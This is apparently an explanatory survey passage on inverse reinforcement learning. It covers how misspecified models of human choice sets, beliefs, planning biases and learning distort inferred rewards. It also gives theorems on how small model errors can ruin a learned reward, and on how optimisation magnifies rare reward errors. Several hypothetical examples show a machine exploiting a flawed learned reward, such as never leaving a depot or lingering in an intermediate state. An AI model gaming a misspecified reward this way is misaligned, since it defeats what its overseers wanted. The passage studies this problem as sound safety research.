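Even if we knew exactly what an agent wanted, its past behaviour might not tell us what it will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent maximises a known score and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observe it. But we can't see its world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what.

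In their main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. Treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the system prescribes treatment 1. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had naturally. Two world models agree perfectly with everything observed so far but disagree about these patients:

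| World model | Success of treatment 0 | Success of treatment 1 | The system prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| B | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The system's past prescriptions cannot show which model it has. Testing it on patients who take the second drug would show this, but the hospital may have hoped to avoid such a test.

Bellot and colleagues also work out when an observer can rule out a decision. In this example, the observer knows how each treatment works for patients who already had the fixed blood pressure, but must allow for any result among the rest. Measured as a share of all patients, the known results put treatment 1 ahead by 20 percentage points. The other 60% of patients could move the comparison by up to 60 points in either direction, so the system might consider treatment 1 anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better. If 95% of patients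 had already had that blood pressure, the rest could reduce the lead by only 5 points, and a 20-point lead would be enough to rule out the other treatment. Behaviour is therefore a better guide to a new situation when that situation was already common in the data.

More varied data can remove much of this uncertainty. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent that is told how its environment has changed and responds with a new policy each time. If the agent has low regret under every change in a broad class, its behaviour reveals an approximate model of what causes what in the parts of the environment that affect its score. The approximation becomes exact as regret falls to zero. But the theorem requires that the observer knows what the agent wants and that the agent responds almost perfectly to every change, and neither is true when a machine tries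 to learn human values.

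## Ways the model of the human can be wrong

Some wrong assumptions about a person do little damage. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, for example, that misjudging how random a person's choices are only rescales the inferred reward. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Other mistakes change what the person seems to want, such as being wrong about what they could do, what they knew, how they plan, or whether they are still learning.

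### What the person could do

Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who wrongly assumes someone could have taken an action may conclude that the person strongly prefers not to take it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this kind of error systematically in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull packet with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

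The shopper's choice set, the options they actually chose from, contained one packet, but the robot assumed it contained two. If a person picks an option outside the assumed set, the robot can detect that its assumption is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues therefore looked only at choices within the assumed set. They classified the errors by how the real and assumed sets overlap and by whether the person had access to the best option in either set.

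| Class | Did the person have the best option? | What the robot assumes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Only some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | All of the person's options, plus others | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some of the person's options, plus others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All of the person's options, plus others | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Some of the person's options, plus others | 2.059 |

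The numbers come from simulations in four small grid worlds, where the reward depended on a route's length, the lava along it and whether it reached a goal. For each class, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of choice sets per grid. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set. The robot then inferred the reward twice, once with the correct set and once with the wrong one, and acted on each result. Regret here is the return lost by using the wrong set instead of the correct one, so it is negative when the error helps.

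Median regret was zero in every class, so a typical error was too small to change the robot's policy. A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. The high mean for B3 comes from a few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.2 for the worst case in A3 and 1.6 in B2.

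In the extreme cases, the person's choice was the worst of the options the robot assumed they had. In one example, the person could choose between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the person could also have taken several shorter routes with less lava, and it left out the route they had rejected. It therefore inferred that the person wanted long routes and lava, when the true reward penalised both.

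The same thing can happen at the lawn. Suppose a fence blocks the path, but the observer can't see it. The courier can cross only the lawn or a flower bed. A courier who cares about plants gets a reward of 1 for the path, 0 for the lawn and −3 for the flower bed. An indifferent courier gets 1, 2 and 2. The observer starts out considering the two types of courier equally likely, uses β = 1 and sees the courier cross the lawn.

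| Options the observer assumes | Probability that the courier cares, after one crossing | After three crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn and flower bed (correct) | 66% | 87% |
| Lawn, flower bed and path | 39% | 20% |
| Lawn and path | 27% | 5% |

Crossing the lawn is evidence that the courier cares, but an observer who is wrong about which options the courier had counts it as evidence of indifference, and further crossings make the conclusion worse. Freedman and colleagues advise designers to assume too many options rather than too few, because this makes B3 less likely. In the courier's case, following that advice reduces the error but does not reverse it.

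The main experiments used random choice sets, so we can't tell from them how often real people produce the extreme cases. Another test used a plausible human bias. People may take the word "goal" to mean the end of a route, and so consider only routes that finish there. The robot's choice set also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this one extra route led to a regret of 0.666.

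Sometimes it isn't clear that the person made a choice at all. Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex. Software that labels the blow as an action treats it as evidence of the pilot's values. Whether that is correct depends on what went on in the pilot's head, which the recording doesn't show.

### What the person knew

Suppose someone walks to a cafe without knowing that it has already closed. If inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that people know all the relevant facts, it can't explain the trip by a wish for coffee, because a person who wanted coffee and knew the opening hours would have gone somewhere else. Steinhardt and Evans note that IRL would infer some other preference, such as a liking for walks. A machine trained on that reward would suggest more walks instead of telling the person the opening hours.

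The errors in their other examples are harder to fix. A person who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. A person who keeps forgetting passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. Standard models of limited information don't help much here, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

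One remedy is to treat beliefs as unknown and infer them together with preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that does this for characters choosing where to eat on a small map. One character takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. If the character firmly believed the shop was open, the route suggests that the character likes noodles; otherwise, it is no evidence either way. The program assigns a probability to each possibility. Human subjects who saw the same map also offered the closed shop as an explanation. One wrote that the character had ended up "settling for vegetarian cafe".

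People can also be wrong about how the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and steered as though gravity were weaker than it was. An observer who assumed they understood the game might have concluded that they didn't much mind crashing.

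Reddy and colleagues instead looked for the game physics under which the players' actions would have made the most sense, and found a slower version of the game. Their software then replaced each player's action with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. This is good evidence that the players had sensible goals and mistaken beliefs. In a separate simulation, standard IRL learned the wrong reward from a player with mistaken beliefs, while IRL that used the fitted beliefs learned an accurate one.

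The method works only if the observer already knows the goal in some training tasks, usually several. With a single task, an observer could explain any behaviour by supposing the player believes every button leads straight to the goal.

An observer can also assume that someone knew less than they did. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example. Treatment A is better for the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. Doctors check each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset doesn't include the readings. Standard IRL may then infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the inferred reward for B is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than for A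 for every patient. A machine that maximised this reward would give B to everyone, including the quarter for whom A is better.

Benac and colleagues measure how much information might be missing. Their method finds the smallest adjustments to each patient's reward that would make the recorded decisions look nearly optimal. In a cancer treatment simulator, the average adjustment grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as they hid more of the patients' data. In real intensive care records, standard IRL matched 63% of the clinicians' decisions, and the adjusted version matched 89%.

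The method assumes that the clinicians were right, so the better match doesn't show that they were. Adjustments for individual patients could account for real mistakes as easily as for missing facts. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that someone who trusts the data more than the clinicians could reasonably prefer the explanation that the clinicians made mistakes.

### How the person plans

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes but treats them as random, whereas many human mistakes are systematic. Procrastination is a well-studied example. Economists and psychologists often explain it by hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first few days of delay and slowly after that. A simple version divides the value by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers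 $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, this person changes their mind and takes the $100.

The same formula can make someone put off a task they care about. Suppose a task takes effort worth −1 and brings a reward worth 2.5 the day after it is done. Doing it today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25. Doing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33, so the person waits. The comparison is the same every day until the deadline, when the only alternative is not doing the task at all. That is worth 0, which is less than 0.25, so the person does the task.

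Steinhardt and Evans simulated what an observer would infer from such a person. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her reward by 1, and the observer wants to know the reward R she places on finishing. Delay carries a tiny penalty, so a perfect planner would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the ninth.

One behavioural model assumes that Alice plans optimally apart from random mistakes. Under this model, six days of waiting make it almost certain that R is below 1, which means that finishing isn't worth the effort to her. An assistant that trusted the model might drop the task from her calendar. When Alice does the work on the last day, the model can explain the whole sequence only as very erratic behaviour, and its estimate of R returns to roughly where it began, despite nine days of data from someone who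 did care. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting as well as random mistakes, and it never gives high probability to Alice not caring.

Long-term plans can make a person's values hard to infer, even when the person plans well. In Steinhardt and Evans's example of someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, "enjoys boring work" can predict more of the actions than a nearly correct account of the goal. Training for predictive accuracy will then select the false explanation. The error becomes visible if a short cut to the goal appears, because the false explanation predicts that the person will carry on with the boring work.

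A model that explains behaviour better can still predict it less accurately. Understanding a person's goal should help an observer predict the details of their behaviour, since someone studying for an exam reads differently from someone who likes reading. Steinhardt and Evans think this argument is reasonable but give a counterexample from language modelling. Linguists expected models built on the grammatical structure of sentences to predict text best, but simpler models that treated a sentence as a chain of words did better. Grammatical structure improved predictions only in uncommon sentences. The example doesn't show how often a better explanation of human goals would predict behaviour less accurately.

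Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which here would mean what happens on day 100. But someone has to know which day matters, and the data may not include it. They point out that an internet company may have records of a student reading course notes on most days but none of the exam or the internship that followed.

Frequent choices can similarly mislead an observer. Evans and colleagues showed their program a character who ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, taking a long route to the cafe that avoided passing a donut shop. A model without time-inconsistent planning infers that the character prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. The full program assigned a 59% probability that the character preferred the cafe and had given in to temptation on the other two trips. Of 50 people who saw the same three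 trips, 54% (±7 points) agreed. People were about evenly divided, so it would be hard to call either answer correct.

Predicting a person's behaviour perfectly would not always settle what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in all these situations, but most people would still not want an AI assistant to offer him cigarettes. Their judgement relies on what they know about addiction, an example of the normative assumptions that, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, no amount of behaviour can supply.

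### Whether the person is still learning

A new user of a film service might try a comedy, a western and a documentary before discovering that they like thrillers. An observer who assumes that each choice reflects a settled taste would conclude that they like all four equally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses film recommendations as its example and studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what they want. In its setup, the learner takes one action in each of T rounds and sees the reward. The observer sees only the actions and estimates the reward function after every round.

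The answer depends on how the learner learns. One possibility is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per round shrinks towards zero:

Σₜ ( R(a*) − R(aₜ) ) ≤ f(T), where f(T)/T → 0

Here a* is the best action and aₜ is the action the learner takes in round t. The left side is the learner's total regret over all rounds. The learner can make any number of early mistakes as long as later mistakes are rare enough or cause little enough regret.

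An observer can always find out what such a learner likes best by guessing, in each round, that the learner's previous action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer that acts on these guesses has a total regret of at most 1 + f(T), because it makes one arbitrary guess at the start and then repeats the learner's mistakes one round later. With several states, the observer needs an arbitrary guess for each, so the limit becomes the number of states plus f(T).

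Recovering the full reward function is impossible in general. A learner who happens to pick the best action in the first round and never tries anything else has no regret, and would behave the same way whether the other actions were all just as good or all worthless. Whatever the observer predicts, its total error grows in proportion to T in at least one of these two cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the error still grows in proportion to T if the observer only tries to predict how often a Boltzmann-rational person with the true reward would take each action.

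Identifying the best action may be enough for a machine that copies the learner in an unchanged environment. But if a courier finds the path on the first day and never leaves it, an observer can't learn from the courier's behaviour that the lawn is better than the railway line. If the path closes, a machine trained on the inferred reward has to choose between them.

An observer can learn more from a Boltzmann learner, which chooses according to the Boltzmann formula using reward estimates that gradually approach the truth. Because β stays fixed, the learner always takes inferior actions occasionally. An observer who knows β can therefore estimate the difference between two actions' rewards from the logarithm of the ratio of their counts, just as for a person who has finished learning. Suppose a courier's true rewards are 1 for walking around and 0 for crossing, with β = 1. For the first ten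 days, the courier has no idea which is better and does each half the time. From then on, the courier walks around 73% of the time. If the counts match these rates, the observer estimates a difference of 0.47 after 20 days and 0.89 after 100. The estimate keeps approaching the true value of 1 as the first ten days become a smaller share of the data.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the observer's error that follows this pattern. If the learner's total error grows no faster than √T, the observer's grows no faster than roughly √(T log T), so the average error per round falls towards zero. But the limit gets looser as the rarest action gets rarer, and it applies only after the learner has taken every action at least once. Couriers won't cross the railway line, so the guarantee never applies to the one action whose reward matters most. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an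 observer can predict the choice probabilities of a fully trained Boltzmann learner without this dependence on rare actions.

### When a known bias helps

A Boltzmann learner's mistakes are useful because their frequency depends on the reward. Systematic biases can be useful for the same reason, as Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021). They simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and the belief that they could control chance events. An observer who knew the bias then tried to identify the true reward. In 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions each, the observer learned more from biased behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour if the bias had the right strength and there were enough data. The one exception was the bias based on prospect theory, which includes loss aversion.

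A clear example is a driver merging into another lane. The driver has one of four possible reward functions, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so an observer learns almost nothing about which one the driver has. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges normally if they care little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if they care a lot. On a measure of how much the observer learns, where identifying the reward function exactly would score 1.39, the short-sighted driver's behaviour scores 0.70 and the far-sighted driver's scores 0.004.

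These gains depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as valuable as the distant one.

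Modelling the person as short-sighted, without knowing how short-sighted, usually still gave better inferences than assuming Boltzmann rationality, even when the model used the wrong mathematical form of short-sightedness. However, each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several at once, possibly including some that psychologists haven't discovered. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the inference against it. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, so that the demonstrations reveal more about the reward.

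## How large an error a slightly wrong model can cause

Researchers can make behavioural models more accurate, but never perfect. If a nearly correct model always led to a nearly correct reward, the remaining errors would not matter much, and every improvement in the model would make the learned reward safer to use. But if a tiny error in the model could ruin the reward, no realistic amount of research on human biases would be enough to make the reward safe.

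Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that the error in the learned reward usually shrinks with the error in the model of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and a 2024 follow-up, found that some errors in the model do no harm, while others, however small, remove any useful guarantee about the learned reward. These mathematical results are compatible because the two groups measure error differently and allow different sets of reward functions.

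### A small deviation in the worst place

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a behavioural model by the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions. If a courier walks around the lawn on 73% of days, the divergence is about 0.002 when the model predicts 70% and 0.46 when it predicts 27%. They measure the error in the learned reward by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

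Their first theorem concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any behavioural model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person stays within the limit in every state, and each recorded action was the most likely one for them.

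Their example can be pictured as a person setting a dial between 0 and 1, where a single parameter determines whether the person likes low settings or high ones. The true parameter is almost 0, so the person likes low settings. But they also greatly overvalue a tiny range of settings at the very top, and are about a billion times more likely to choose one of these than the model predicts. The observer sees one action, a setting of 1, and concludes that the parameter is almost 1.

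The divergence stays small because the sliver is narrow. At a divergence of 0.01, the person would choose a setting in the sliver about once in 2,000 turns. Such a setting counts as the most likely action only because probability per unit of width is highest there. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice, since it requires a bias at exactly the recorded actions but not at nearby ones. A long, typical record would also contain very few settings from the sliver.

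### When a better model guarantees a better reward

The second theorem needs a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less popular, raising it further can't make the action popular again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

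E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where θ̂ stands for the inferred parameters, θ* for the true ones, and D for the KL divergence averaged over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, each candidate reward can be scored by the average log-probability that the model gives to the person's actions. A perfect model would achieve the highest possible score, and the true reward under the imperfect model scores exactly D below that. The inferred reward is the highest-scoring candidate, but it can't outscore a perfect model, so it beats the true reward by at most D. Strong log-concavity means that a reward at distance x from the inferred one scores at least cx²/2 lower, so the true reward is at most √(2D/c) away. Halving this maximum distance requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

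The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on c, which can be tiny. Let β = 1, and let d be how much better walking around is than crossing. If d lies between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2, and a courier who walks around 73% of the time instead of the predicted 70% can change the inferred d by at most 0.15. If d can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, c falls to 0.000045, and the same divergence allows an error of up to 9.8. The curve is almost flat at the ends of this range because a courier behaves much the same whether crossing is worse by 9 or by 10. The guarantee is therefore weakest for actions that are much worse than the alternatives.

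Log-concavity can also fail outright. Hong and colleagues construct a small grid in which going up is the best first move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

### Tests in grid worlds and Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues then tested whether ordinary biases cause sudden, large errors. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1, and risked getting stuck in lava worth nothing. Three moves in ten slipped in the wrong direction. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, so the dangerous route to the goal looked too attractive to them. Others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. The error in the inferred value grew gradually with the divergence, and a small divergence never came with a large error.

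The results were similar in Lunar Lander, where the unknown was the landing pad's horizontal position. The simulated pilots either misjudged how far their thrusters would push them sideways or had not finished learning the game.

Ten people also played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow properly for gravity and to crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the ten players' pooled flights and treated it as the true human policy. The observer's model was a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal pilot. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the human policy's share of the mixture rose.

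This evidence is encouraging but narrow. Every experiment had a single unknown number within a known range. The model of the ten players improved by moving straight towards the right answer, whereas real researchers might correct one bias and leave another in place. The setup was also unlikely to produce a rare disaster, since an error in the position of the pad affects every landing.

### Errors that leave the best policy unchanged

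In 2023, Skalse and Abate asked the stricter question of which differences between the model and the person would, given unlimited data, still produce a learned reward with exactly the same best policies as the true reward, or the same ranking of all policies.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly identifies the best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if the person's mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the path is worth 1 to a courier, the lawn 0 and a flower bed −3, and the courier takes the path 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. With β = 1, the observer infers that the path is better than either alternative by ln 18, or about 2.9. A machine trained on this reward correctly takes the path, but if the path closes, it treats the lawn and the flower bed as equally good.

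β is the only thing the observer can be wrong about and still get the whole ranking right, because a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. A wrong β did change the observer's confidence in the earlier calculation about the courier, but that calculation used three walks and two hypotheses whose rewards had a fixed scale.

This result assumes that the person has the same β everywhere. If a courier is careful near flower beds and careless near lawns, an observer who assumes a single β will misjudge how much flower beds matter relative to lawns. Similarly, if the ranking has to be exact, maximum causal entropy tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness. The optimality model tolerates no error at all.

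### A distance between reward functions

Asking whether two rankings are identical doesn't distinguish a small error from a disastrous one. In 2024, Skalse and Abate therefore used a distance called STARC, which Skalse and other colleagues had introduced. It first strips a reward function R of everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Of all the rewards that potential shaping and redistribution can turn R into, take the smallest, measured by the sum of the squared rewards, and rescale it to length 1. Call the result s(R). The distance is then

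d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In the flower bed example, the distance between the learned reward and the true one is 0.39. A reward of zero everywhere has s(R) = 0, so its distance from any reward that distinguishes between policies is 0.5. A learner can therefore guarantee a distance of 0.5 without using any data.

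Skalse and Abate report proofs that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret in the worst case, where regret is a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Any other distance with both properties is equivalent to this one up to constant factors.

By this measure, opposite rewards can produce nearly identical behaviour. Suppose walking around the lawn is worth 0.001 more than crossing it. With β = 1, the courier walks around 50.025% of the time. If crossing is worth 0.001 more instead, the courier walks around 49.975% of the time. The distance between the two rewards is 1, but an observer would need roughly 16 million deliveries to tell them apart, and a model that is off by 0.05 percentage points could lead us to infer the opposite reward. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness,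 including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

Skalse shows in a 2025 thesis that considering only large rewards doesn't exclude such faint preferences, because shaping can add large numbers to a faint preference without making it any stronger. Setting a minimum size for the reward that remains after the shaping is removed would work better. If there is also a maximum, and the person is Boltzmann-rational in a finite environment, then sufficiently similar behaviour does imply similar rewards. But if the maximum is high enough to allow for the railway, where crossing is worth −1,000, the behaviour has to match to a precision that no record of it could reach.

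### Why a small error in the discount rate matters

Potential shaping, which adds gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, leaves behaviour unchanged only if the discount rate is g. Suppose a learned reward contains shaping for a rate g₁ and a machine then uses the reward with a rate g₂. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms come to

Σₜ g₂ᵗ ( g₁Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ) = (g₁ − g₂) Σₜ g₂ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(s₀)

The machine gains g₁Φ on entering each state after the first and loses Φ on leaving it one step later, when the loss counts for only g₂ times as much. If the rates are equal, these amounts cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy because they all start in the same state. Otherwise, each later state adds (g₁ − g₂) times its potential. With g₁ = 0.99, g₂ = 0.98 and a potential of 1,000, that is 10 units a step.

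Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and infers a reward shaped by a potential of 1,000 at the courier's depot and 0 elsewhere. The shaping subtracts 1,000 − 990 = 10 from the reward for each step the courier stays at the depot, and 1,000 once when the courier leaves.

| | Total at rate 0.99 | Total at rate 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot forever | −10 / 0.01 = −1,000 | −10 / 0.02 = −500 |
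| Leave at once | −1,000 | −1,000 |

At 0.99 the two totals are equal, so the shaping has no influence and the machine goes out to deliver parcels. At 0.98, staying is better by 500. Even earning 2 a step from deliveries forever would be worth only 2 / 0.02 = 100, so the machine never leaves.

The person's behaviour doesn't limit how large the potential can be. Even if the discount rates differed by only 0.0001, a potential of 100,000 would leave an error of 10 units per step. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount rate is wrong by any amount, the distance between the learned and true rewards can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5 in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The theorem covers every behavioural model that is insensitive to shaping, including all three standard ones.

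Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that the divergence between the model and the person is at most proportional to the error in the discount rate, and with strong log-concavity this also limits the error in the reward. But shaping doesn't change the probability of any action, so adding it leaves the log-probability constant and strong log-concavity fails. Their guarantee therefore applies only to sets of rewards in which no two differ only by shaping, as in the grid worlds, where only the value of the goal was unknown. The limit on divergence is also loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit is 400, but someone who always takes the same action has a divergence of only 1.4 from a model that chooses among the four at random.

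A wrong discount rate does no harm in one case, when developers train the machine at the same wrong rate that the observer assumed and in the same environment. The machine's best action in each state is then the one that the person took most often, which is the right action if the person is Boltzmann-rational. The error becomes dangerous when developers train at a different rate or the environment changes. Both are easy to imagine, since developers often choose discount rates somewhat arbitrarily and published estimates of how people discount vary widely.

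Errors about the environment's dynamics are harder to cancel in this way, because the machine has to act in the real environment. Suppose an observer believes the caretaker sees 25% of crossings, when the real figure is 26%. Redistribution could leave the observer with a reward of 750 for a crossing the caretaker sees and −250 for an unseen one. The average reward per crossing is then 0 at 25% but 10 at 26%, so a machine trained on it will cross every lawn. Skalse and Abate give an example with two rewards that both favour moving right on a slippery floor. On a floor that isn't slippery, one favours moving right and the other left.

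### What narrower assumptions could save

Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters, which Hong and colleagues use, is a poor measure of error. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its parameters a lot without changing any decision, while the two faint preferences about the lawn are opposite but have similar parameters. The second example is weaker evidence against the measure, because mistaking one faint preference for the other loses little return. If a learned reward is within ε of the true one for every action in every state, a machine that maximises it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in true return.

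STARC measures the loss as a share of what is at stake, so the same mistake appears as a total loss. Which measure is better depends on why the preference looks weak. Someone who chooses carelessly about important things behaves just like someone who chooses carefully about trivial ones, and an observer who doesn't know β can't tell them apart.

The objection to the uniqueness assumption is stronger. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best and treat the ambiguity of rewards as a separate problem, but in the depot example that ambiguity turns a small error in the discount rate into a large error in the reward. Skalse and Abate also complain that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and that nobody has shown when to expect it. Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that it holds for several natural biases, but they warn that anyone who relies on the bound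 when the condition fails could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

The negative theorems also have a weakness, because they describe worst cases over very broad sets of rewards. A model fails if a single pair of rewards breaks the guarantee, even if no real person would have either reward. A learner that prefers small rewards would not choose a potential of 1,000 at a depot when 0 fits the behaviour equally well.

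Skalse considers this reply and finds that assumptions about only the learner or only the true reward are not enough to support it. Whichever reward the learner prefers among those that fit the behaviour, a person with a very different reward could have behaved the same way. Limiting both is more promising. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the true reward belongs to some set, such as rewards that are zero in most situations, and the learner chooses only from that set. If the model is robust within the set, there is at least a 95% chance that the learned reward will be close to the true one.

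A suitable set is hard to find, and neither of the following examples fits human values. Skalse and Abate point out that if the reward is nonzero for only one transition between states, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are best. Skalse describes another case, in which the person can earn a reward only on the second step, so a wrong discount rate multiplies every return by the same factor and is as harmless as a wrong β.

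A more realistic restriction lets the reward depend on the state and action but not on the next state. This rules out redistribution on its own, and Skalse suggests that errors about the environment might then do less damage. However, Skalse and Abate had already noted that shaping and redistribution together can still produce different rewards of this form. These rewards include the average potential of the next state, so a mistake about where actions lead can still change the ranking of policies.

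A limit on the size of rewards would help more in the depot example, where the learned reward includes a penalty of about 1,000 for leaving. If rewards had to be between −20 and 20, the potential at the depot could be at most about 20. The wrong discount rate would then add only 0.2 a step, which is less than the reward for a delivery. But the limit would also rule out the true reward for crossing the railway.

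## How optimisation seeks out the rare errors in a learned reward

In the example of the 10,000 gates, a robot that could choose its own deliveries turned a rare error into a daily one. The harm such an error can do depends on how much more often it occurs under the policy than it did in the test.

### How far a policy can magnify an error

Let μ(s, a) be the share of test cases with state s and action a, r̂ the learned reward and r the true reward. The mean error on the test is

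e = Σ μ(s, a) · |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)|

Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, where later steps count for less according to the discount rate γ. The weights of the steps, 1, γ, γ² and so on, add up to 1/(1 − γ). The learned reward therefore misjudges the policy's return by

Σ d(s, a) · (r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)) / (1 − γ)

Now suppose that the policy takes no action in any state more than C times as often as the test does. Then d is never larger than C · μ, so

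error in the return ≤ C · e / (1 − γ)

Suppose one situation makes up 1 in 10,000 test cases, and the learned reward is wrong by 100 there and right everywhere else. The mean error on the test is then only 0.01. A policy that encounters the situation at the same rate has C = 1 and the same average error per step, so with γ = 0.99 the error in its return is 1. A policy that stays in the situation permanently has C = 10,000 and an error of 100 per step, so the error in its return is 10,000. A test of 1,000 random cases would also have a 90% chance of missing the situation and so finding no error.

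Theorists call C a concentrability coefficient, and *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) traces the idea to work by Munos in 2003. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) defines one version as the largest ratio, over all states, of how often a policy visits a state to that state's probability under a reference distribution. If the policy can reach a state to which the reference distribution gives zero probability, the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, however small e is.

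The same reasoning limits regret. A policy that maximises the learned reward scores at least as well under it as the truly best policy does. If it is worse in reality, the learned reward must undervalue the best policy, overvalue the trained one, or both:

regret ≤ undervaluation of the best policy + overvaluation of the trained policy

Test data from people who do the task well cover the best policy, so the first term is likely to be small. The second term is harder to limit because training selects the policy with the highest score, and errors in a policy's favour raise its score.

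Even a small error can have a large effect if the policy can collect it at every step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that can pass through an intermediate state, which is useful only as a means of reaching a goal. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent then has to wait about 1,000 steps for another chance, pursuing the goal averages about 0.1 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives 5 for each step in the intermediate state, the best policy under that reward stays there and never reaches the goal.

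In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the shift away from the test distribution has a known form. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as exponential tilting. When developers penalise departures from the original model, the ideal result of training is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k · r̂(y))

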